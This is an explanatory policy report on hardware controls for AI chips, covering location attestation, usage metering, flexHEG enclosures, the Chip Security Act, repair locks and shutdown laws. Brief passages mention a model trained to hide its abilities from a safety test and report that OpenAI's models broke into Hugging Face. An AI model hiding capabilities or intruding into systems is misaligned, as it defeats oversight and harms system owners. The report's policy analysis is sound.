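Every copy of an AI model has to run on a chip, including copies whose owners have altered the model's refusals. People cannot copy chips the way they copy model weights, and the most powerful AI chips come from a few designers, chiefly the American company Nvidia. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to build controls into the hardware. These controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that report or restrict where the chip runs or what people do with it.

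Most of these mechanisms concern which country a chip is in or how much computing its owner does. They cannot distinguish a request for nerve agent instructions from a chemistry lesson, so they are better suited to enforcing export controls and limits on training very large models than to preventing misuse of a model that is already public.

### Six mechanisms and their keys

All the mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signer's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Knowing who holds the private key therefore helps identify who controls a mechanism.

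The other controls depend on signed firmware. The chip maker signs each firmware version, and the chip will not start a version without a valid signature. The owner therefore cannot install firmware that leaves out a control, but the maker can add one in a later version.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or state. Each chip signs with its own private key, and the maker vouches for the matching public key. James Petrie, a hardware security researcher, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia also runs an attestation service that compares a chip's report with reference values.

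A location check combines attestation with timing. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message to sign and measures how long the reply takes.

Usage metering counts the calculations a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case with the chip. The cheapest design would reuse the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

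A meter can also enforce an expiring licence. An outside party signs a licence that tops up the allowance, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. That party can refuse to renew the licence.

The remaining mechanism limits how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Chips could use their keys to identify each other and block connections that would take a group above a set size. A low enough limit would also restrict people who only run open models. Kimi K3's weights need the memory of 18 H100s, so a limit of 16 would prevent a university from running the model on H100s in the usual way.

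| Mechanism | Who holds the private key | What happens if the outside party disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Chip maker | The chip keeps running its current version |
| Attestation | Each chip, with the maker vouching for it | The chip can still sign, but nobody updates the list of compromised chips |
| Location check | Each chip; somebody must also run the landmarks | Nobody learns where the chip is |
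| Usage metering | Each chip, which signs its count | The count continues, but nobody reads it |
| Expiring licence | Licence issuer | The chip stops when the licence or allowance runs out |
| Limit on connected chips | Each chip, plus whoever signs the rule | The limit stays at its last setting |

An expiring licence differs from most operator-dependent safeguards, because if the operator disappears, the chip itself stops working, for honest and dishonest owners alike.

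The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief with one chip's key can impersonate that chip, while a thief with the maker's firmware key could write software that every chip of that type would accept.

### The location calculation

A timed reply gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 3,000 km and the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within about 1,000 km.

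The larger figure is safer because part of the route might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. Even 1,500 km excludes Shenzhen, where, according to Transformer, vendors have openly sold smuggled H100s. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

The calculation rules out some places but does not pinpoint the chip, which could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. More landmarks narrow the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond,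 so small timing errors matter. This is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which side of the border a chip in a border town is on.

Satellite navigation would be more precise outdoors, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

### Delays, relays and stolen keys

Delay can only make a chip seem further away. A busy network or an indirect cable might increase the response time from a data centre in Singapore to 30 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip was within 4,500 km of the landmark, an area that includes Shenzhen. A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling, and the operator should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

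The time the chip takes to sign the message also counts as delay. An operator could subtract it to get a tighter limit, but this is risky because the chip may sign faster than the operator assumes. If the operator allows 4 milliseconds for signing, a 10-millisecond reply seems to put the chip within 900 km, but if the chip signed in 1 millisecond, it could be 1,350 km away.

A relay is a computer near the landmark that passes the question to a distant chip and sends back the answer. It can defeat a check based only on the reply's internet address, but not one based on timing, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. The random number prevents the relay from replying with answers the chip signed in advance.

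A stolen key defeats the timing check. If someone copies the private key out of a chip and puts it on a computer in Singapore, that computer can reply quickly while the chip is in Shenzhen. The calculation is still correct, but it now gives the location of the copied key instead of the chip. The check's reliability therefore depends on how hard the key is to extract and whether the maker notices when the same identity appears twice.

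A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Somebody has to follow up, usually by asking the owner or sending an inspector.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, flexHEG, would make the chip itself serve as an inspector that rival states could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

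Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit with its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would wipe the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the device's claims. Designers could also make the system destroy the chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. The detection system would be separate from the rest of the device so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

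The enclosure would also hold a general-purpose computer called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all data and instructions going in and out. It could encrypt what leaves the enclosure and sign statements about what the chip had done. Devices could recognise each other and combine their records. A laboratory could then prove that it had used less than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or how it trained the model.

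In this basic form, the device only provides evidence. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run unless the model passes a safety test. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a test would be hard to make reliable, because a developer could train a model to hide its abilities.

They want the whole design to be open source so that any government could check it for hidden functions. Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so the parties would also need to monitor how suppliers made the enclosures and processors.

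FlexHEG could also let developers offer closed models that run on users' own machines, as an alternative to hosted and open-weight models. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run it, with its filters in place. A hospital could then use the model without anyone else having to store its conversations, and the developer could make the hospital's access irrevocable. This would address some of the complaints about hosting. But the hospital could not remove the filters or copy the weights elsewhere, and it could fine-tune the model only if the rules allowed it. Researchers could not freely study the model's internals.

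The method would do nothing about weights that developers have already published, since people can run those on ordinary chips.

### Who would control the rules

Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be the owner alone, a group of states jointly, or somebody in between.

If the owner sets the rules, there is no central operator. The owner can use the device to prove claims to other people, much as a company might hire an auditor. But a rule the owner can change at any time does not restrain the owner, so other people would want a commitment the owner could not undo.

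Several states could instead control the chips jointly. Suppose five states hold keys and the chips accept new rules only when three of them sign. No state can then impose a rule alone, which protects against the kind of order that shut down Fable in June 2026. But any three can still impose a rule on the other two and on every chip owner.

The power to block a rule matters as much as the power to pass one. If n states hold keys and k must sign a change, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. With five states and three required signatures, any three states can block a change. Requiring four signatures makes a bad rule harder to pass, but it also lets any two states stop an update.

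Blocking an update would ordinarily leave the old rules in force. However, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be required to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or stop working. The aim is to get security fixes and new rules to every device, but a group able to block updates could then shut down the chips by waiting. The more signatures an update needs, the fewer states it takes to do this.

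Two features of the design could reduce the danger. The interval between updates is adjustable, so the states could lengthen it when relations were bad. The possible basic rules that Petrie and colleagues list also include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which are tasks that stay permitted whatever happens later. If these tasks included running a model on a small number of chips, most users of open models would be fairly safe from a dispute between governments.

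Joint control therefore divides central control instead of removing it. Only the keyholders can change the rules, even if an open-source design lets everyone read them. An owner who is not a keyholder still depends on other people's decisions about the chip, although those decisions need wider agreement than an order to one company.

### How much of this exists

No flexHEG device is on sale. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. According to Ansari, it is still unclear how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

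Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Little of the available monitoring technology is inside the chip, according to these ratings.

| Way of monitoring computing | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | They miss privately owned computers |
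| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Currently deployable with cooperative hosts; near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among several hosts |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other large computing jobs look similar |
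| Metering on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari also ranks cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and enforcement embedded in hardware among the least mature mechanisms. An international treaty would need these most. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take four more years to become common enough. If work began in 2026, that point would therefore come between about 2031 and 2034. By then, other countries may make more of the world's advanced chips, which would weaken any scheme that relies on a few manufacturers.

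Ansari also argues for a lower standard of physical security than flexHEG's. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist tampering by a state, while Ansari would accept enclosures on which tampering leaves visible signs, similar to the approach of international nuclear inspectors. This is more realistic for the next few years, but it requires someone to inspect the chips.

Attestation and rough location checks already exist as products. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free service that uses a program on the customer's computers to send information about the chips to the cloud. The service uses this information and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia described the service as optional when it announced it in December 2025.

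On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. It gave no start date. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

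According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the Hopper generation onwards, including the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Without attestation, reports are easier to fake. Researchers have already demonstrated a location check on H100s, so the hardware is not the obstacle.

A smuggler is unlikely to install Nvidia's program. The new requirement may still help, because a neocloud that secretly sold its chips would have to explain why those chips had stopped reporting.

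### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 in response to smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

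The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its prospects were good. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders then agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. The same package included two related bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

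The wording may therefore still change. The version that its House sponsor offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The department could choose from four options:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site
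- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed location checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it. Only the third option has to involve the chip's own software or firmware, so the Act could take effect without requiring any chip to report its location.

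Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner with notice could move chips before the inspector arrived. The one-year deadline is also twice the 180 days in the 2025 version. If the bill passes in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips, says Nvidia took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's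 representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it became easier to believe less than three weeks after the interview, when Nvidia announced that it would require a form of location checking from its foreign neocloud customers. The Association's objection may still apply to reliably checking every exported chip while smugglers try to evade the system. Nobody has tried location checking at that scale.

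The cost looks manageable. Transformer cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimating that the firmware update would cost under $1 million. The institute estimated that the system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Nvidia's public objection has been about trust. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said there should be "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it repeated that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and added that they had no hardware tracking technology.

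A timed location check needs none of these, because a signed reply gives nobody the power to stop the chip or read its data. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the bill and claims that it explicitly forbids them. The June text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. That does not necessarily forbid the department from requiring them, and the same passage preserves its other enforcement powers, so legislators who want a prohibition should write it into the bill.

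Foreign customers would have reason for suspicion even without the bill, because anyone who accepts a company's signed firmware has to trust that the next version will not add a restriction. After the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, a buyer in Berlin might reasonably wonder whether the government could give Nvidia a similar order. This distrust could push some buyers towards Chinese chips, although those were still far behind when Transformer examined the question in 2025.

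### Home users and universities

The Act would not affect people who run open-weight models on gaming cards or laptops in any country. The June text covers export-controlled chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes other graphics chips, ordinary processors and most network switches, and it does not apply to any chip inside the United States. An American university could run a large cluster of Nvidia's best chips and have no new duties unless it sent some abroad.

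A university in Nairobi that imported the same chips might have to admit inspectors or keep the machines connected to the internet so that they could respond to a landmark server. If it kept them offline to protect medical data, it would probably need inspections instead. The Act would also cover a later transfer to another owner in Kenya, which could complicate resale. These requirements would not limit which models the university ran or how it changed them.

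Researchers who rent chips from a neocloud outside the United States may come under Nvidia's monitoring sooner. Fleet Intelligence collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network activity, but not the text that a model handles. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from similar data with 95% accuracy, so a monitoring company might be able to tell that a customer was training a model, but not what the model was for.

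Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. If the new bill covered chips in university clusters, the licence issuer could stop a university from running an open-weight model on its own hardware, even if the model's developer objected.

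## Effects on repair, resale and modification

A lock on a device can check for things such as a valid signature, a registered serial number or an unbroken case, but it cannot detect why somebody is opening the case. A smuggler removing a location check and a technician replacing a failed memory chip may need to open the same sealed unit, and the lock stops both. Petrie and colleagues concede a similar limit for software, where a chip that searches a computer system for flaws cannot detect whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them.

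Makers usually deal with this by authorising certain repairers. That helps owners only while the maker stays in business, serves their country and charges a price they can afford.

### Four kinds of lock

| Lock | What an owner or independent repairer cannot do | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Install firmware that the maker has not signed | Measured on graphics cards |
| Paired parts | Fit a working part from another device | Well known on phones; predicted for AI chips |
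| Tamper-proof enclosure | Open the case without wiping its keys | Predicted for AI chips |
| Remote licence check | Use the device normally after the licence expires | Predicted for AI chips |

To pair parts, a maker records which serial numbers belong together in one device. If a repairer fits an identical part from another device, the software may disable a function or show a warning until the maker approves the part. Ansari describes a proposed "Fixed Set" design for AI chips that would have much the same effect. Chips would exchange data at full speed only within a pre-authorised group, so a replacement for a failed chip would communicate slowly with the rest until somebody authorised it.

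The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would wipe its keys when anyone opened it, even to replace a faulty memory chip. After a successful repair, the repairer would still need whoever issues the keys to set the device up again.

Ansari also cites a licensing design in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day calculation would take more than three months. An owner who missed a renewal because of a broken network connection would face the same slowdown as a smuggler.

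Nobody has measured these effects, because no AI chip with such controls is on sale.

### Signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

Signed firmware has a longer record. Nouveau is an open-source driver that lets the Linux operating system control Nvidia graphics chips. Its developers wrote it largely by working out for themselves how the chips behave.

Nvidia's chips start at a low clock speed, which the driver has to raise. Starting with Maxwell 2, a generation released in 2014, this required firmware signed by Nvidia. In the talk *nouveau*, Airlie, a developer of the open-source driver of that name, explains that Nvidia supplied some signed firmware for the project but none that could change the speed.

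Larabel (2017), in *Nouveau Linux 4.10 Mesa 13.1-dev Benchmarks*, measured the open driver's performance in the game Counter-Strike at high resolution. An older card without the restriction, the GTX 780 Ti, ran at 18 frames a second at its starting speed and 75 after Larabel raised the speed. The newer GTX 980, which he could not speed up, managed 8.6. Phoronix's *Open-Source Nouveau Linux 4.10 + NvBoost vs. NVIDIA Proprietary Linux Driver Performance* attributes the newer cards' low performance to the missing speed control. The two cards differ in other ways, so the older card's own results are a better guide to the effect of speed control, without which it lost about three-quarters of its performance. Owners could avoid the loss by using Nvidia's closed driver, but they could not inspect or change that driver.

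Nvidia later removed much of the problem for newer chips. It added a processor to them and moved much of the driver's work into firmware that runs there (Corbet, 2023, *A Nouveau graphics driver update*). Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship this firmware, which lets the open driver run the chips at full speed. Nvidia still controls the firmware, and in 2023 many of its functions were undocumented and its interface could change between versions. Relations have also improved, and an Nvidia engineer co-presented *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), a talk on an open-source successor to Nouveau.

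Owners of chips from before 2018 gained nothing from this. On its status page, the Nouveau project sees "little hope" of controlling the speed of three generations of chips whose firmware Nvidia must sign, including the chip in the V100, a data-centre processor from 2017. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the new driver supports only later generations. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's 580 series of drivers is the last to support the older chips, and Arch Linux tells owners of older cards to switch to a legacy version in *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support*. The legacy version still works, but if it stops working with new releases of Linux, people with sound hardware will have only an open driver that cannot run their chips at full speed.

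### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia restricted how buyers could use its new RTX 3060 graphics card. Cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that gamers wanted, so the company designed the card's driver to recognise the calculation used to mine Ethereum and run it at about half speed. Wuebbling (2021) announced the limit in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, along with a separate range of cards for miners.

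Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with the RTX 3060 lasted less than a month. The company then released a driver that removed the limit on some cards because it still contained code meant for internal development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies.

Nvidia made later cards reject the faulty driver. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) says Nvidia probably did this by blowing tiny fuses inside the new chips so they would no longer accept older firmware. The same technique could stop owners from going back to firmware that predates a restriction. From late May, Nvidia also applied the limit to newly made cards of three higher-end models (Windows Central, *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*).

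A year later the mining company NiceHash said its software could fully unlock some of these cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia's next major driver removed the limit. The release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). One owner's card now mined twice as fast as before, and PC Gamer tested the new driver on its own card for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

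The limiter had to recognise only one published calculation, which is easier than detecting AI misuse would be. Even so, Nvidia accidentally disabled it on the first cards. Nvidia also introduced, tightened and dropped the limit without needing owners' agreement.

### What a lock does to resale value

One of the mining cards, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as Nvidia's A100 data-centre processor, with much of its capability disabled. It cost about $5,000 in 2021. OSnews found that after Ethereum mining ended, cards from closed mining farms were selling second-hand in China for $400 to $500. Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (2024) describes an owner who repaired a card that would not power on, fitted water cooling and used it to simulate electromagnetic fields in circuit boards.

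In 2026 somebody released a tool that reportedly made up to 80 gigabytes of memory usable on cards sold with 10. Second-hand prices then rose quickly, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. They were at least double the earlier Chinese figures, which suggests that the lock had removed much of the card's resale value. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different years and perhaps different markets.

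Unlocking kept usable hardware from going to waste, but it also created a problem for export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the A100 to China since 2022, and the unlocking tool made cards already on sale there more like an A100. An official enforcing those controls could reasonably see the tool as a way around them.

### What the law lets an owner do

In the United States, it can be illegal to break a digital lock on a device you own. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a computer program, so copyright covers it, and the ban can therefore restrict repair as well as copying. The ban does not cover every lock. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected Lexmark's attempt to use it against a company whose chips let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers.

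Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. The table compares the most relevant ones, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, with Oregon's repair law.

| Rule | What it permits or requires | Does it cover an AI chip in a data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-device exemption | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair of devices "primarily designed for use by consumers" | No, though it may cover a gaming card |
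| Vehicle, medical and commercial-kitchen exemptions | Repair of those kinds of equipment | No |
| Network-device exemption | Running other lawful software on routers and switches | No, though it may cover the switches between chips |
| Security-research exemption | Good-faith testing and correction of security flaws | Yes, but not for ordinary repair |
| Oregon's 2024 repair law | Limits on parts pairing in consumer electronics | No |

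The consumer exemption defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, so the owner of a gaming card could not rely on the exemption to remove a limit that the card had when new. The exemption for vehicles also allows "lawful modification".

All these exemptions let people break a lock. They do not let anyone sell tools for breaking it, which section 1201 restricts separately, and they do not require the manufacturer to provide a key. Permission alone would not have helped Nouveau's developers, who needed firmware that only Nvidia could sign.

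In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended a new exemption for repairing commercial kitchen equipment but turned down one for AI security research (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

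The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets aside one class for repair, with comments from supporters due on 7 December 2026. Petitions closed in August, so any exemption that nobody has proposed will probably have to wait for the following cycle. The office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical devices, which opponents have challenged. The original grant of that exemption is also under appeal, according to Kerwin (2026), *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*. Hospitals' experience with it suggests that a repair business should not depend on an exemption lasting.

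Oregon's law bars manufacturers from using parts pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance or show misleading warnings. It covers electronics that people generally buy for personal or household use, which excludes AI servers. Colorado's law also restricts parts pairing, and its broader wording may cover some business equipment. Legislators who want to give owners of AI hardware a right to repair it should name that hardware in the law.

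### Locks that protect owners

Some locks benefit device owners. Signed firmware can stop an intruder from hiding malicious code in a chip, where it might survive even a complete reinstallation of the operating system. This is especially useful for rented computers, because a new customer cannot easily check whether the previous one left malicious code behind. Parts pairing makes stolen phones worth less to thieves who sell them for parts, and a licence check could make stolen AI chips harder to sell.

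These benefits do not require the maker to hold the only key. The owner of a Google Pixel phone can unlock it, install an operating system signed with their own key and lock it again. Unlocking erases the phone's data, so a thief cannot read it this way, and the phone shows a warning at start-up that it is running different software. An AI chip could likewise accept the owner's firmware and report the change in its attestation, so that a cloud customer or an inspector could decide whether to trust the chip.

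Giving owners a key would defeat a lock meant to restrain them, such as a location check against smuggling. A compromise for these locks could follow the exemption for games consoles, which lets people break a lock to repair or replace the optical drive if they restore the lock afterwards. A rule for AI hardware could let independent technicians open an enclosure on the same condition, and require whoever issues the keys to re-register the repaired device promptly at a fair price. Some smugglers might pose as technicians, so technicians would probably need to keep records and accept inspections.

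### Repairing the model itself

A model may need repair because it has faulty files, a political slant or poor performance in a language. People who hold the weights can fix these problems themselves or use someone else's fix. Customers of a hosted model can report the problem and wait, or use whatever fine-tuning the provider offers.

In January 2025 Microsoft published the weights of its Phi-4 model. Within days Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, found errors in the accompanying files, including an incorrect end-of-reply marker. Unsloth published a corrected copy, and Microsoft later adopted the fixes. Mistakes in what a model has learned are harder to correct, because changing the weights to fix one answer can affect others.

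DeepSeek's R1 avoided some subjects that are politically sensitive in China or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions on these subjects and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the model reasoned as well as before. A tamper-resistant defence such as SpecDef would have made this bias harder to repair.

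Researchers in Tokyo adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Japanese in a project called Swallow. They added Japanese characters and words to the model's vocabulary, then trained it further on a large collection of Japanese web pages. Its performance on Japanese tasks rose sharply and kept improving as they added text, up to 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning services for hosted models do not normally let customers change the vocabulary.

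When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users could ask OpenAI to keep the model available, but had no way to keep a copy themselves. By contrast, when Runway took down its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other people uploaded copies and the model remained in use.

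Preserving withdrawn models can cause harm. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found child abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. They recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. People could disregard that advice because they could keep withdrawn models.

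## Laws that assume a provider stays in charge

A government can make a recommendation to withdraw a model legally binding, but this works only if the party it binds can comply. Many AI rules require actions that are routine for a company hosting a model, but a company that has published a model's weights can take those actions only for the copies it still runs.

| Duty | Hosted model | Copies that other people have downloaded |
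|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The provider searches its logs | The developer sees nothing |
| Report incidents | The provider reports what its monitoring finds | The developer can pass on what it hears from victims, researchers or the press |
| Recall a version | The provider replaces it on its servers | The developer can take down its own page and ask other sites to do the same |
| Shut down | The provider stops the servers | Only the owner of each copy can stop it |
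| Revoke a licence | The provider closes the account | The developer can send a notice and sue, if the licence allows revocation and it can find the user |

When a rule imposes one of these duties, "the model" could mean only the copies on the developer's own servers or every copy in the world. Which copies the duty covers often depends on a few limiting words, such as "controlled by", "knowingly" or "to the extent technically feasible".

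### SB 1047 and the meaning of "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators rewrote the definition of that term at least twice, largely because of open models.

An early version of California's SB 1047 covered all copies and derivatives on computers controlled by the developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It made an exception for licences not granted "on a discretionary basis", which roughly meant open licences that anyone can accept. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) records that the California Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret and feared that developers would be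 liable for uses they could not control.

The committee's June amendments defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch, but the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. The later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applies that condition to the model as well, so the developer of an open-weight model only had to be able to stop its own training runs and servers.

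The bill's duty of care went further, extending to derivatives outside the developer's control. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers had to consider later modifications in their tests, and they could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that hosted its own model could have counted its filters toward meeting this duty, but an open-weight developer would have had to assume that someone would remove the model's refusals, and to show that the model would still be acceptable without them.

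Under the June version of the bill, a person who altered a model became responsible for it once they had used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the amount that brought a new model under the bill. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee safety up to that point. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could start to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, the company had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

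In August, the bill's author added a second condition. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. This protected universities and small companies, but it also meant that a criminal who stripped out a model's safeguards for less than that would not count as its developer, so the bill's duties stayed with the company that released the original.

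Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention open models or the shutdown duty.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would create a shutdown duty. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

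The sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that one had occurred, it could order a company to take any of these shutdown or suspension measures. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

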